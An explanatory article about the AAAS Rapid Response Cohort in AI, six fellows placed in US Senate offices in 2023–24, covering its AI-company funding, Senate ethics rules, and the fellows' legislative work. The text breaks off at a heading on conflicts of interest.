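# The AAAS Rapid Response Cohort in AI: Six Fellows in the US Senate, 2023–24

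## What was the Rapid Response Cohort in AI, and how was it set up?

The Rapid Response Cohort in AI was a group of six specialists whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed in the US Senate for a year, beginning in September 2023, to advise senators and their staff on artificial intelligence. AAAS is a nonprofit scientific society in Washington that publishes the journal *Science*. It put the group together in a single summer, outside its usual yearly calendar. A former Microsoft executive suggested the idea and helped raise the money, some of which came from AI companies. Five fellows joined the offices of individual senators, and the sixth joined a committee's staff.

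AAAS has been sending scientists into government since 1973, when its Science and Technology Policy Fellowships (STPF) began with seven fellows on Capitol Hill, according to the STPF Alumni Network's *Who We Are*. The programme now places more than 250 people a year across the federal government and has about 4,000 alumni. Most fellows go to executive agencies. AAAS counted 276 fellows in the 2023–24 class, of whom only 38 served in Congress.

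A congressional fellow does a staff member's job, usually for a year, while someone outside Congress pays the stipend. The fellow takes instructions from the host office and afterwards leaves or looks for a permanent post. Several scientific societies run such schemes, including the engineers' society IEEE-USA, which funds scientists with doctorates, and the American Physical Society, which funds physicists.

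A fellow's work depends a good deal on whether they join a senator's personal office or a committee. A personal office serves the senator and the home state, so its policy staff follow whatever the senator cares about or has to vote on. IEEE-USA says the average senator has nearly 70 staff, but they are split between Washington and the home state, and they include teams that answer mail, help constituents or handle communications. A committee covers a fixed area of law, and each party has its own committee staff, who prepare hearings and work on bills in that area. In *Math Meets Congress*, Gibbons, a mathematician, describes a year as an AAAS fellow with the majority staff of the Senate's homeland security and governmental affairs committee, working on issues that included federal grants, data policy and AI. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth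 describes working for the banking committee "on the Democrat side".

### Why Congress was short of technical staff

Congress once had its own technologists at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes how the office worked. The head of a congressional committee would ask for a study, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve the result. The committee then got the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary. Some of the OTA's answers were quick reactions, while others were long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It produced about 750 reports in 23 years.

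Congress closed the OTA in 1995, during House Speaker Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. The office then cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, remembers it as the in-house think tank that lawmakers called when a frightening new technology appeared, and wants it rebuilt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken on part of the OTA's work. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a one-for-one replacement.

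The OTA's closure explains only part of the shortage. The OTA wrote reports for committees but did not lend staff to senators who needed a draft bill read quickly. That kind of help has to come from an office's own staff, and offices had little money to hire specialists. Travis Moore, once the legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, described the result in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), the Politico report that supplies much of the cohort's public history. About a decade earlier, Moore had to work out Waxman's position on a bill about sharing cybersecurity information, found nobody in Congress who could answer the technical questions, and ended up asking a big tech company. The experience left Moore "deeply uncomfortable". Moore later founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that has placed technologists in congressional offices since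 2016. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of its fellows would like to stay in Congress afterwards, but just under a third are able to. People with the right skills were therefore willing to work in Congress, but Congress was not paying for the posts.

OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 made this old weakness urgent. Within months senators wanted to legislate on AI, and the companies that made it were offering suggestions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to the Senate in May 2023 in favour of safety requirements for AI companies, possibly including government licensing or registration. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) covered that testimony along with a warning from Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament working at Stanford, who advised members of Congress to consider what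 any company's proposal would mean for its profits. This is sensible advice, but an office can follow it only if someone there understands the proposal well enough to see whom it would help.

The Senate was also about to hold the AI Insight Forums, nine Senate-wide meetings between September and December 2023. *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025), a set of lecture slides by one of the six fellows, describes these forums. Each brought in 20 or more experts from companies, universities, unions, the military and elsewhere, compared with about three witnesses at an ordinary hearing. Only senators and staff were in the audience. The subjects included the workforce, elections, copyright, national security and what Wagstaff calls "doomsday scenarios". To get much out of the forums, a senator needed someone to prepare with.

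Three years later, Irwin reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* (October 2026) that still no House member appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Offices usually assigned AI to a staff member who already covered several other subjects.

### From a dinner to the Senate in two months

The idea for the cohort came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive and long-standing member of AAAS. He still advised Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, Mundie asked AAAS's chief executive, Sudip Parikh, whether the incoming class of fellows had any focus on AI legislation. This account of the conversation is Mundie's own, as told to Bordelon.

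Mundie's argument was based on timing. AAAS recruits one class a year. The 2023 class was ready to start, and the next would not start until September 2024. If Congress took up AI before then, AAAS would have no specialists there to advise it. AAAS seldom runs fellowships on a single issue, but Mundie argued that this was an exception, a "once in a hundred years phenomenon". Parikh eventually agreed.

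The argument holds up fairly well on timing, because all nine Insight Forums fell in the gap between the two classes and a fellow who arrived in September 2024 would have missed every one. But Mundie overstated the case in telling Parikh that without a new class no specialists would be advising Congress in that period. Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, who both later took a fellow from the cohort, already had AI fellows funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and TechCongress had its own people working on AI policy. The expected burst of lawmaking did not happen either. Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, reviews the AI provisions that Congress passed in 2023–24, such as pilot programmes for the Navy and studies of airport efficiency, and concludes that it took no action to regulate AI. In July 2023, though, a major AI law within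 the year had looked quite possible.

Once Parikh had agreed, AAAS moved very quickly for an organisation that normally works to an annual cycle. It emailed its call for applicants on 21 July, at most three weeks after the dinner. Ahearn forwarded the email that afternoon to a mailing list for linguistic anthropologists, noting that some of them might well qualify (*Urgent*, 2023). Applicants had about two weeks, until 5 August, to apply, and the fellowship was to begin on 1 September.

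AAAS wanted people who knew about AI, but its list of suitable fields extended beyond computer science to robotics, health technology, psychology, economics and political science. Applicants needed a doctorate, a master's degree with three years' experience, or a bachelor's with five. Ahearn, a former fellow, contrasted this with the regular fellowship, which required a PhD. Former fellows could apply, as could current fellows who had no placement for the coming year. The looser requirements make sense for a programme that had two weeks to find people who could move to Washington at short notice, and they suited a field in which much of the expertise is in companies rather than universities.

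By AAAS's count more than 130 people applied. It chose six, fewer than one in twenty. Wagstaff, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, has published the dates of one successful application, and they show how little time anybody had:

| Date (2023) | Step |
|---|---|
| July | Mundie puts the idea to Parikh over dinner |
| 21 July | AAAS sends out the call for applicants |
| 5 August | Applications close |
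| 15 August | A panel interviews Wagstaff by video |
| 18 August | AAAS offers Wagstaff a place |
| 30 August | Wagstaff flies to Washington |
| 1 September | Start date in AAAS's call |

Wagstaff had twelve days between the offer and the flight.

Accounts differ on when the fellows started work in the Senate. AAAS says most of them started in September, but Bordelon reports that AAAS placed them in October. The evidence from the time favours September. The STPF Alumni Network (2023) welcomed the cohort, together with the regular class, in its September–October newsletter. *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), an entry by the law firm Akin dated 5 September, lists all six host offices and describes the fellows as "now working" in them. If that date is right, some fellows must have been matched with offices before they arrived or within days of arriving.

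October may still be the correct date for when some fellows started in their offices. Congressional fellows generally do not join an office as soon as they arrive. In the American Physical Society's programme, as Johnson (2023) describes it, they spend two weeks in orientation, then interview on Capitol Hill and choose an office. UC Santa Cruz said that one of its neuroscientists, a member of AAAS's next AI cohort, would begin work with a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2024. Most likely, the fellowship began at the start of September 2023 and one or more of the six joined their offices some weeks later. It ran for a year, and Oregon State University expected Wagstaff to be in Washington through August 2024.

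### The six fellows and their host offices

AAAS let the fellows interview with Senate offices and choose where to work, so an office that wanted one of the six AI specialists had to persuade that person to come. The fellows seem to have been in a strong position. Wagstaff counts 36 AAAS congressional fellows that year, slightly below AAAS's own figure, for about 90 openings across all subjects.

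The backgrounds below are as Wagstaff lists them. The last column gives each host's most visible connection with AI or with the fellow's field.

| Fellow | Background | Host office | The host's connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serena Booth | PhD, MIT; University of Texas at Austin; Google | Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs (Democratic staff) | Handles law on banking and housing, including the use of AI by financial firms |
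| Soribel Feliz | Microsoft; Meta; State Department | Bill Cassidy, Republican, Louisiana | Senior Republican on the Senate committee for health, education and labour |
| Cynthia Bailey (AAAS listed her then as Cynthia Lee) | PhD, UC San Diego; Stanford | Martin Heinrich, Democrat, New Mexico | One of Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three chief partners on AI legislation |
| Kiri Wagstaff | PhD, Cornell; NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; Oregon State | Mark Kelly, Democrat, Arizona | Former astronaut, with work on aviation and commercial space as well as AI |
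| Rebecca Voglewede | PhD, Tulane; the National Institutes of Health's deafness institute | Mike Rounds, Republican, South Dakota | Another of Schumer's three chief partners on AI legislation |
| Eoghan Stafford | PhD, UCLA; Centre for the Governance of AI | Ron Wyden, Democrat, Oregon | Sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill on automated decisions |

Five of the six had doctorates. Two had worked for large technology companies, Booth at Google and Feliz at both Microsoft and Meta. Bordelon pointed this out because Google and Microsoft also helped fund the programme. The fellows' backgrounds were more varied than the phrase "AI experts" suggests. Wagstaff had spent 19 years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where the work included machine learning for space exploration, while Stafford came from a research centre on AI policy and Feliz had been at the State Department.

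Four of the hosts were Democratic, counting the banking committee, chaired by Sherrod Brown of Ohio, and two were Republican. Democrats then held a narrow majority in the Senate, so the hosts leaned somewhat more Democratic than the chamber, though an exact match was unlikely with only six fellows, who were free to choose their offices. Bordelon describes the hosts as key offices in the AI debate. That description fits Heinrich and Rounds best, since they were helping Schumer run the Senate's work on AI. For the others, AI was one interest among several, or a topic that came up in a field they already covered.

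All six hosts were in the Senate, although AAAS's call had offered help to the personal and committee offices of "Members of Congress", which would include the House of Representatives. Any AI bill would also have had to pass the House, then under Republican control.

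## Who paid for the cohort, and what kept the funders at a distance?

AAAS, not the Senate, paid the six fellows, using money it had collected for the purpose. When it first announced the cohort, it described the donors only as a consortium. In December 2023, AAAS told Politico that five companies (Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia) had supplied about 35 percent of the money, and that scientific foundations, nonprofits and individual donors had supplied the rest. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* relays these figures from Bordelon's report.

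Google and OpenAI had never funded an AAAS technology programme before this cohort, and AAAS's chief program officer acknowledged to Politico that no other group of AAAS funders had included so many leading AI companies. The main STPF gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. The difference is probably due partly to the fact that most STPF fellows work in executive agencies, which have their own budgets.

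The accounts of the cohort by AAAS, Bordelon and the fellows don't give a total budget, a stipend or a full list of donors, though AAAS's annual reports or tax filings may. The only gift of known size is $150,000 from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that runs its own technology policy fellowship. Horizon probably gave more than the average company did. The five companies together paid 35 percent of the total, an average of 7 percent each, which would reach $150,000 only if the programme cost more than $2.1 million, or about $357,000 per fellow. The University of Michigan's *Science and Technology Policy Fellowships* lists the usual stipend at $89,000, or $534,000 for six fellows. Training, insurance and AAAS's own staff would add to that, but they are unlikely to have quadrupled it.

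If the whole programme cost $1 million, which is a guess, the companies together paid $350,000, a very small sum by their standards. Five large technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023).

### Mundie and the companies

Mundie helped to raise the money by telling friends who ran the companies about his plan, and he made a small donation himself.

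Mundie told Politico that the initiative was personal, that he was not acting for any company, and that his friends had decided for themselves whether to give. Google, IBM and OpenAI said they gave to help Congress understand and regulate the technology. Nothing in the public record contradicts Mundie's account, though it rests on his word alone. Still, a personal initiative can rely on business connections. The heads of these companies heard about the plan from someone they knew, who was also an adviser to Microsoft and OpenAI.

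### AAAS's safeguards

AAAS's main protection was to take the companies' money itself and pick the fellows. Its chief program officer told Politico that the companies had no influence over whom it hired or which offices the fellows joined. This fits AAAS's general practice, since its *Expectations of STPF Staff* assigns the programme's own employees to recruit candidates, manage selection and placement, and handle the payments.

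The arrangement prevents a company from choosing a loyal employee and sending that person to the senator whose bill worries it most. AAAS may still want to please its donors, particularly if it hopes they will fund another year. It also agrees to give host agencies or other funders an annual report on the fellows' activities, which gives funders little influence but keeps them in some contact with the work.

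The fellows' freedom to choose among offices is a second barrier. AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature*, the form that STPF applicants sign, requires fellows to be "free agents" who decide for themselves whether to accept a placement, so AAAS could not have promised a donor that a fellow would work for Heinrich or Rounds. A fellow might prefer an office whose views suited the companies, but neither the companies nor AAAS could insist on it.

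Under the same form, fellows are responsible to their host office and may not give "special considerations of any kind" to anyone who contributes to their pay, including AAAS. A fellow who slipped Google an early draft of a bill, or got Microsoft's lobbyists a meeting as a favour, would break this rule. The rule does much less to prevent influence that involves no favours. A fellow who has spent years at a technology company may sincerely believe that a licensing scheme is a good or bad idea, and may tell the senator so. AAAS could hardly forbid that, because offices take fellows for their advice.

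People who come straight from a company must resign before the fellowship starts and cannot take a sabbatical or temporary leave instead. *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a Senate fellow who worked on an energy bill while still on the staff of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a federal laboratory that a private contractor runs. The bill would probably have benefited the laboratory, which paid the fellow $90,868 that year. POGO did not accuse the laboratory of using the fellow to shape the bill, but it saw the appearance of a conflict of interest. Under AAAS's rule, a Google engineer could not keep a Google job and salary during the fellowship. The engineer could still hope to return to Google afterwards, because the form does not restrict later jobs or require anyone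 to sell shares.

The form requires fellows to report any activity, job or financial interest, including shares, that could bias their work or appear to. Reporting a conflict does not disqualify an applicant, and the form has no provision for telling the public about it. Disclosure lets AAAS and the host office keep a fellow away from a particular bill, provided that the fellow is candid and somebody acts on the information. Fellows also need their host office's approval to give talks and an ethics officer's clearance to accept speaking fees, and they may have to leave the board of any organisation that lobbies Congress.

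Under one clause of the form that applicants sign, sponsors are also responsible for not creating conflicts of interest. Sponsors don't sign the form, so it can't bind Nvidia. Any promise from the companies would have to be in their own agreements with AAAS.

It is also unclear whether the six AI fellows signed this form, which was for the general STPF class that began in September 2023. AAAS recruited the AI cohort separately, with looser requirements. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy*, a forum post that reprinted AAAS's call for the cohort, noted that the two were different programmes. Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that AI applicants could "now" apply through the STPF application, which suggests that earlier AI applicants had used a different application.

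AAAS probably held the six to similar terms. It referred to them as "AI-STPF fellows" in its call, and it expects fellows in general to follow its own ethics policies and those of the host office. The resignation rule most needs confirming, because a cohort on AI was likely to attract people from AI companies.

Whatever the six fellows signed, these safeguards cover only how fellows behave and cannot affect the earlier choice of subject. By paying for specialists in AI rather than in housing or drug prices, the donors helped decide which subject senators would get free help with. Senators did want help with AI, so the donors were hardly imposing it on them, but companies with a large stake in AI law paid part of the cost.

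### What the Senate allows

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is probably not what lets nonprofits pay for fellows in the Senate, although Lazzaro wrote in a column that it lets them do so on Capitol Hill. Lazzaro was writing about fellows whom Open Philanthropy funded, but the same explanation would cover AAAS's fellows if it were right.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies exchange staff with state governments, universities and certain nonprofits. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* lists the agencies that can take part, including executive agencies, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the now-closed Office of Technology Assessment. The list does not name the Senate or the House, although the government's personnel office may add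 "similar agencies" of the legislative branch. Anyone lent to the government must also have spent at least 90 days in a career job with the lending organisation, but AAAS had recruited its six fellows only weeks before they started. Some of the fellows in executive agencies, whom Lazzaro also discusses, may well have been placed under the Act.

Senate Rule 38 forbids private donations, in cash or in kind, towards a senator's official work. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the money must come from public funds, the senator's own pocket or leftover campaign funds, and campaign funds cannot pay salaries. A senator therefore could not simply let Microsoft pay for an AI adviser. The Senate's rules allow fellowships if their main purpose is to educate the fellow rather than to get the office's work done. The supervising senator decides whether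 a programme meets that test.

This fits poorly with the reason for the cohort. AAAS had advertised for people to provide "a rapid response to this urgent need on Capitol Hill", which sounds much more like work than education. A year in the Senate can teach a scientist a great deal and still be useful to the senator. But the test is which aim comes first, and the senator who judges that also gets the specialist's help for free.

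The committee's current guidance also bars a fellow whose pay comes "primarily" from a single company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. If the five companies had paid for most of the programme, the Senate could have treated the AI industry as the primary funder and barred the AI fellows from working on AI. The companies' 35 percent share appears to have kept the cohort within the rule, unless much of the individual donors' money also came from people in the industry.

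The committee's guidance is not consistent, however. Its answers to common questions, on the same page, leave out the word "primarily", so a fellow may not work on issues related to the interests of an outside entity that funds the fellowship. Taken literally, this rule would have kept all six fellows from working on AI, since Google plainly has an interest in AI law. It would also make most scientific fellowships impossible, because a physics society, for example, has an interest in physics policy. Offices are therefore more likely to follow the looser version. The committee has updated this guidance since 2023, so the wording of both passages may have been different when the cohort arrived. Under either version, fellows must also avoid the appearance of a conflict, and POGO's *Insidious and Totally Legal Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* describes watching for one as the senator's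 duty.

Rule 41 in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* covers disclosure. An outsider who works full time in the Senate for more than 90 days in a calendar year must agree in writing to follow its code of conduct as an employee would. If someone other than the government pays a person who works there for more than four weeks, the supervisor must report who is paying and how much when the person starts, at the end of each quarter and when the person leaves.

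Higher-paid fellows must also disclose their personal finances. The pay threshold was $132,552 in 2021, according to a Senate Ethics Committee guide for office administrators (2021), and had risen to $150,160 by 2025. A fellow on something like the usual AAAS stipend would be paid well below that, so the public would not learn from these reports whether the fellow owned shares in Nvidia.

Senate offices have not always filed the reports on who pays their fellows. POGO compared AAAS's list of fellows with the Senate's records and found both required forms for only half of the 26 people AAAS helped place in the Senate in 2017–18. For the decade from 2008, it found both for 30 percent. Some forms omitted the source or amount of the money. The Senate had not put the forms online, so anyone who wanted to read them had to visit its records office. AAAS told POGO that it arranged a half-day ethics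 session for its congressional fellows, usually with staff from the two chambers' ethics committees. POGO's figures predate the AI cohort by five years, and filing may have improved since.

Even perfect filings would have revealed little about the cohort's donors, because the Senate does not require a fellowship programme to identify its funders. POGO gives the example of an institute that sends Asian Pacific American fellows to Congress and has Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute among its sponsors. The fellows' forms correctly named the institute but not its sponsors. Similarly, a report that listed AAAS and the stipend amount would have met the Senate's requirements without naming any of the five companies.

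## What did the fellows do in the Senate, and what came after?

Judging by the fullest account, a fellow did much the same work as any other policy adviser in a Senate office, but worked more on AI. Wagstaff spent the year with Senator Mark Kelly. She analysed AI bills from a technical standpoint, developed ideas for new ones and looked for senators of both parties to back them. She met constituents, companies and federal agencies to hear their priorities and concerns, and trained Kelly's staff to use AI in the office. While still in the job, she told Oregon State University that she also attended hearings and briefings and asked agencies where they needed more money or new laws.

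Some of the fellows' work had little to do with AI. Wagstaff also advised on aviation and commercial space because of her NASA background. The donors had paid for an AI specialist, but her host office decided how to use her time.

Much of this work leaves no public record. If an adviser persuades a senator to drop a badly drafted clause, nobody outside the office is likely to hear of it. Wagstaff lists several things Congress can do about AI besides passing laws, such as holding hearings, ordering studies, questioning agencies about their work and deciding how much money they get. A technical adviser can help with all of these, so the number of AI laws passed during the year is a poor measure of what the fellows did. Bills do leave a public record, and Wagstaff has described how she worked on one.

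### The Consumers LEARN AI Act

Wagstaff drew up a list of ideas for AI legislation, and Kelly told her which ones he preferred. One was a bill to teach the public about AI. She had written research papers and grant proposals but never a bill, and had to learn the steps.

The bill addressed the harm to people who misunderstand what AI can do. Wagstaff's main example is lawyers who filed court documents citing cases a chatbot had made up. One group of these lawyers said in 2023 that they had not believed the technology could invent cases "out of whole cloth". By early 2026, a public database that Wagstaff cites listed 891 legal cases involving problems of this kind.

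Wagstaff wanted the bill to cover more than chatbots. Some car insurers, for instance, offer a discount to drivers who share data on how they drive. She doesn't think there is one right answer about whether to accept, but she thinks drivers should understand what they are giving up. Her model was financial education, which has had a dedicated government commission since 2003. She noted that the government's consumer website had nothing on AI.

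The bill gave the Secretary of Commerce three jobs:

- develop a national strategy for AI literacy among consumers
- provide guidance on specific uses of AI, namely personal finance, healthcare recommendations, communication, creative work and business management
- run a public campaign in several languages on what AI can and cannot do, where people come across it, and how to protect their data and avoid being deceived

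Wagstaff, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, says she worked with "an excellent team" to research and draft the bill and to build support for it in both chambers and outside Congress. In her talks she thanks four of Kelly's staff by name, including his legislative director and general counsel. The bill was therefore not hers alone, though her account suggests she was closely involved from the first list of ideas to the final text.

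Finding a Republican to lead the bill with Kelly took some persistence. Wagstaff hoped for a member of the Senate's commerce committee, which would decide whether the bill advanced. One office objected that Kelly was not on that committee. Another was focused on a different AI topic, and a third asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Someone else might co-sponsor the bill but did not want to lead it. Mike Rounds of South Dakota eventually agreed to lead it, although he was not on the committee either.

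Kelly and Rounds introduced the bill on 30 July 2024, about a month before Wagstaff's fellowship was due to end. *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy and Confidence*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, presented it as help for consumers who use AI products without fully understanding them. A matching bill followed in the House on 19 September, according to *Consumer Literacy and Empowerment to Advance Responsible Navigation of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the American Institute of Physics' record of science legislation. Wagstaff credits conversations with House offices for that version, which had one Republican co-sponsor and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A one-year fellowship was just long enough to get a bill introduced, so getting it passed would fall to someone else.

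In June 2024, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, had already proposed a similar bill for a one-year public campaign on AI. Both sat on the commerce committee, which approved their bill on 31 July, the day after Kelly and Rounds introduced theirs. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. In May 2025 the four senators combined the two bills.

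| | Kelly and Rounds's bill | Young and Schatz's bill | Combined bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | S. 4838 | S. 4596 | S. 1699 |
| Introduced | 30 July 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 8 May 2025 |
| Main proposal | National strategy, guidance on specific uses and a public campaign | One-year public campaign | Five-year public campaign, with guidance on specific uses |
| Progress | Sent to the commerce committee | Approved by the committee | Sent to the commerce committee |

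The combined bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2025), drops the national strategy but keeps much of the rest of the version that Wagstaff worked on. It has the same five areas for guidance, in the same order and nearly the same words. It also calls for materials in several languages and advice on protecting personal data. These passages are the clearest remaining evidence of a fellow's work in proposed law.

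Under the combined bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the campaign, which would use television, radio and the internet. The department would teach people how to detect AI-generated media and warn groups especially exposed to AI scams, such as older people. It would have to measure how many people the campaign reached, how they engaged with it, whether they adopted its advice and whether they liked the materials. The bill defines literacy as understanding AI, but it doesn't require the department to test whether people understand AI any better, though the department could add such a test.

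The larger weakness is that the bill authorises no additional funds, so the department would have to pay for five years of national publicity out of its existing budget. This satisfies the office that had asked for a bill costing nothing, but it could also result in a very small campaign.

As of June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act*, a page on the legislation-tracking site LegiList, showed no progress since the bill went to committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

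The original bill put its duties on the government rather than on AI companies. There is no public evidence that any company suggested the bill, and a university teacher with a degree in library science would not have needed a company's prompting to propose public education. Someone worried about the companies' donations could still see a pattern here, since teaching consumers to be careful costs the companies far less than a law on how they build their products. But a literacy campaign would not prevent Congress from also regulating AI.

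### What Booth learned on the banking committee

Serena Booth worked for the banking committee's Democratic staff and left with ideas that would put more pressure on technology companies. In the summary of a talk to AI researchers, Booth calls it a common misconception that AI is not meaningfully regulated. American laws usually apply to an activity whatever technology people use, so many older laws already cover AI.

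Her example is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which Congress passed to help women get loans and other financial services. If a lender turns down an application or offers a worse interest rate, the Act requires it to explain why, even when it relies on an AI system. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, produces systems whose reasoning is hard to trace. Booth argues that the law therefore "effectively precludes" using deep learning to support such decisions.

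That is a strong reading. The Act requires an explanation but does not ban any kind of software, so a lender that could accurately explain a deep-learning system's decision could presumably use the system. The disagreement would then be over whether current methods explain these systems well enough. Either way, a law from 1974 restricts how a bank can use AI in 2026, which supports Booth's broader point.

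She also found gaps in regulators' authority over the technology companies that often rent computing and AI models to banks. Five of the seven federal financial regulators can examine and regulate these suppliers, but the other two, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, cannot. That agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that buy home loans from lenders. If a supplier's AI model treated some mortgage applicants unfairly, the agency could not inspect the supplier under this kind of authority. Booth sees a simple solution, which is to give the agency the same power as the other five.

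Her other proposals are more ambitious. She suggests creating a data protection agency, or a data protection bureau within the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. She also wants to update the rules on practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate, and to help consumers understand and challenge decisions influenced by AI.

Relying on old laws to regulate AI became riskier during the fellowship. Courts had generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, a principle known as *Chevron* deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in June 2024. If a company sues an agency for applying a 1970s law to AI, the agency now has a weaker position because the judge decides what the law means. Booth notes that the ruling affects AI regulation. It also strengthens the case for Congress to write clearer laws,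 even if she is right about how much the existing ones cover.

Booth had worked at Google, which sells cloud computing and helped pay for the cohort. After leaving the Senate, she nevertheless published her support for letting more regulators inspect cloud companies. This is some evidence that the fellows didn't simply serve the donors' interests, but it is weak because the advice she gave inside the Senate may have been different.

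Wagstaff tells audiences that the United States has almost no federal AI regulation, which sounds like the opposite of Booth's conclusion. In *The US Congress is taking on AI*, the introduction to an interview with Wagstaff in *Nature*, Jones (2024) describes US AI regulation as "booming", with 23 AI-related federal laws since 2016. The three are mostly counting different things. Jones counts laws that deal with AI in some way, many of which only pay for research or order a study. Wagstaff means new rules written for AI, while Booth includes general laws that also apply to it.

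During her fellowship, Wagstaff had thought that some of the legislation under debate might be in force by the time she returned to Oregon, but little of it was. The Senate's AI Insight Forums did lead to a bipartisan policy roadmap on subjects such as research funding, worker training, elections and requirements for high-risk uses of AI, but it only stated priorities and had no legal force. In 2025, after the cohort had left, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, whether real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a request.

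### The other four fellows

Much less is public about what Cynthia Bailey, Soribel Feliz, Eoghan Stafford and Rebecca Voglewede did day to day. Inferring their work from what their senators achieved can easily mislead. Ron Wyden, who hosted Stafford, first introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019, four years before Stafford arrived. Heinrich and Rounds helped lead work on the Senate's roadmap while Bailey and Voglewede were in their offices. Both fellows may well have contributed, but many other people did too.

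The same caution applies to the Consumers LEARN AI Act. Voglewede worked for Rounds in the year that Rounds agreed to lead the bill with Kelly. Having fellows from the same small cohort in both offices could have made that agreement easier, but Wagstaff's account does not mention any role for Voglewede.

### Later careers

Wagstaff and Booth both moved to universities and kept working on policy. Wagstaff advises Oregon State University's libraries on AI. The university now has an AI literacy centre that runs seminars and workshops for students and staff. She also sits on the US policy committee of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and on an AI policy group at the American Library Association.

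In her talks, Wagstaff encourages other scientists to advise the government without moving to Washington. She recommends writing a one-page brief and, if possible, delivering it in person. She also urges them to answer the government's public requests for comment. The White House's AI Action Plan drew more than 10,000 comments, but its plan for AI research and development drew only 350. A specialist with limited time would probably have had a better chance of being noticed by commenting on the research plan.

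Booth became an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University, where her research includes AI governance. In July 2025 she was the main instructor at a summer school on AI policy for twenty graduate students. According to Watson School's *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*, the students spent a week at Brown and then went to Washington to meet members of Congress and agency officials. Wagstaff gave one of the talks. So a programme that sent six people to the Senate has indirectly introduced at least twenty more to policy work, although a week or two of teaching provides much less experience than a year on the staff.

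Booth has also co-chaired a subcommittee on AI for the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, according to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Receives An NSF CAREER Award For Inferring AI Specifications* (2026).

In July 2026 Booth joined a group of researchers at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, which studies how economies and communities adopt AI, according to Brown CS's *Serena Booth Has Been Appointed To Microsoft's AI Economy Institute* (2026). Microsoft had helped to fund the cohort, but the appointment came almost two years after the fellowship, and there is no sign that it was connected to the funding. AAAS's standard form would not have prevented the appointment.

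### From an emergency measure to a yearly programme

Mundie had presented 2023 as an exception, but AAAS has run an AI cohort every year since. The 2024–25 cohort included Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist from UC Santa Cruz, who went to the Senate subcommittee that handles spending on energy and water. That subcommittee sets the budget of the Department of Energy, whose laboratories do a lot of AI research, so Congress can shape AI through spending as well as regulation.

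Wood (2025) reports that AAAS again chose six fellows for 2025–26, from more than 230 candidates. About one in 38 was selected, compared with roughly one in 22 for the first cohort. Interest in AI policy had grown, but the first applicants had also been rushed. One new fellow, Guenevere Chen, an associate professor of electrical engineering in San Antonio, joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office to work on AI and health for a term from 2 September 2025 to 31 August 2026.

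These later fellows had many AI bills to read. A search for AI legislation on Congress's website, which Wagstaff shows in her talks, listed 155 bills in July 2025 and 351 in February 2026. The total naturally rises during a two-year Congress, and most of these bills will never pass, but a senator may still need someone to explain what a given bill would do.

For 2026–27 AAAS renamed the programme the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI. "Rapid response" no longer suited a programme in its fourth year, and "legislative branch" allows placements outside the Senate.

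## Should outside money pay for AI staff in Congress?

Critics and defenders of these fellowships mostly agree that Congress has too few people who understand AI, but they disagree about whether donors with an interest in AI law should pay for more of them and whether one-year fellows can fix the shortage.

### Conflicts of interest

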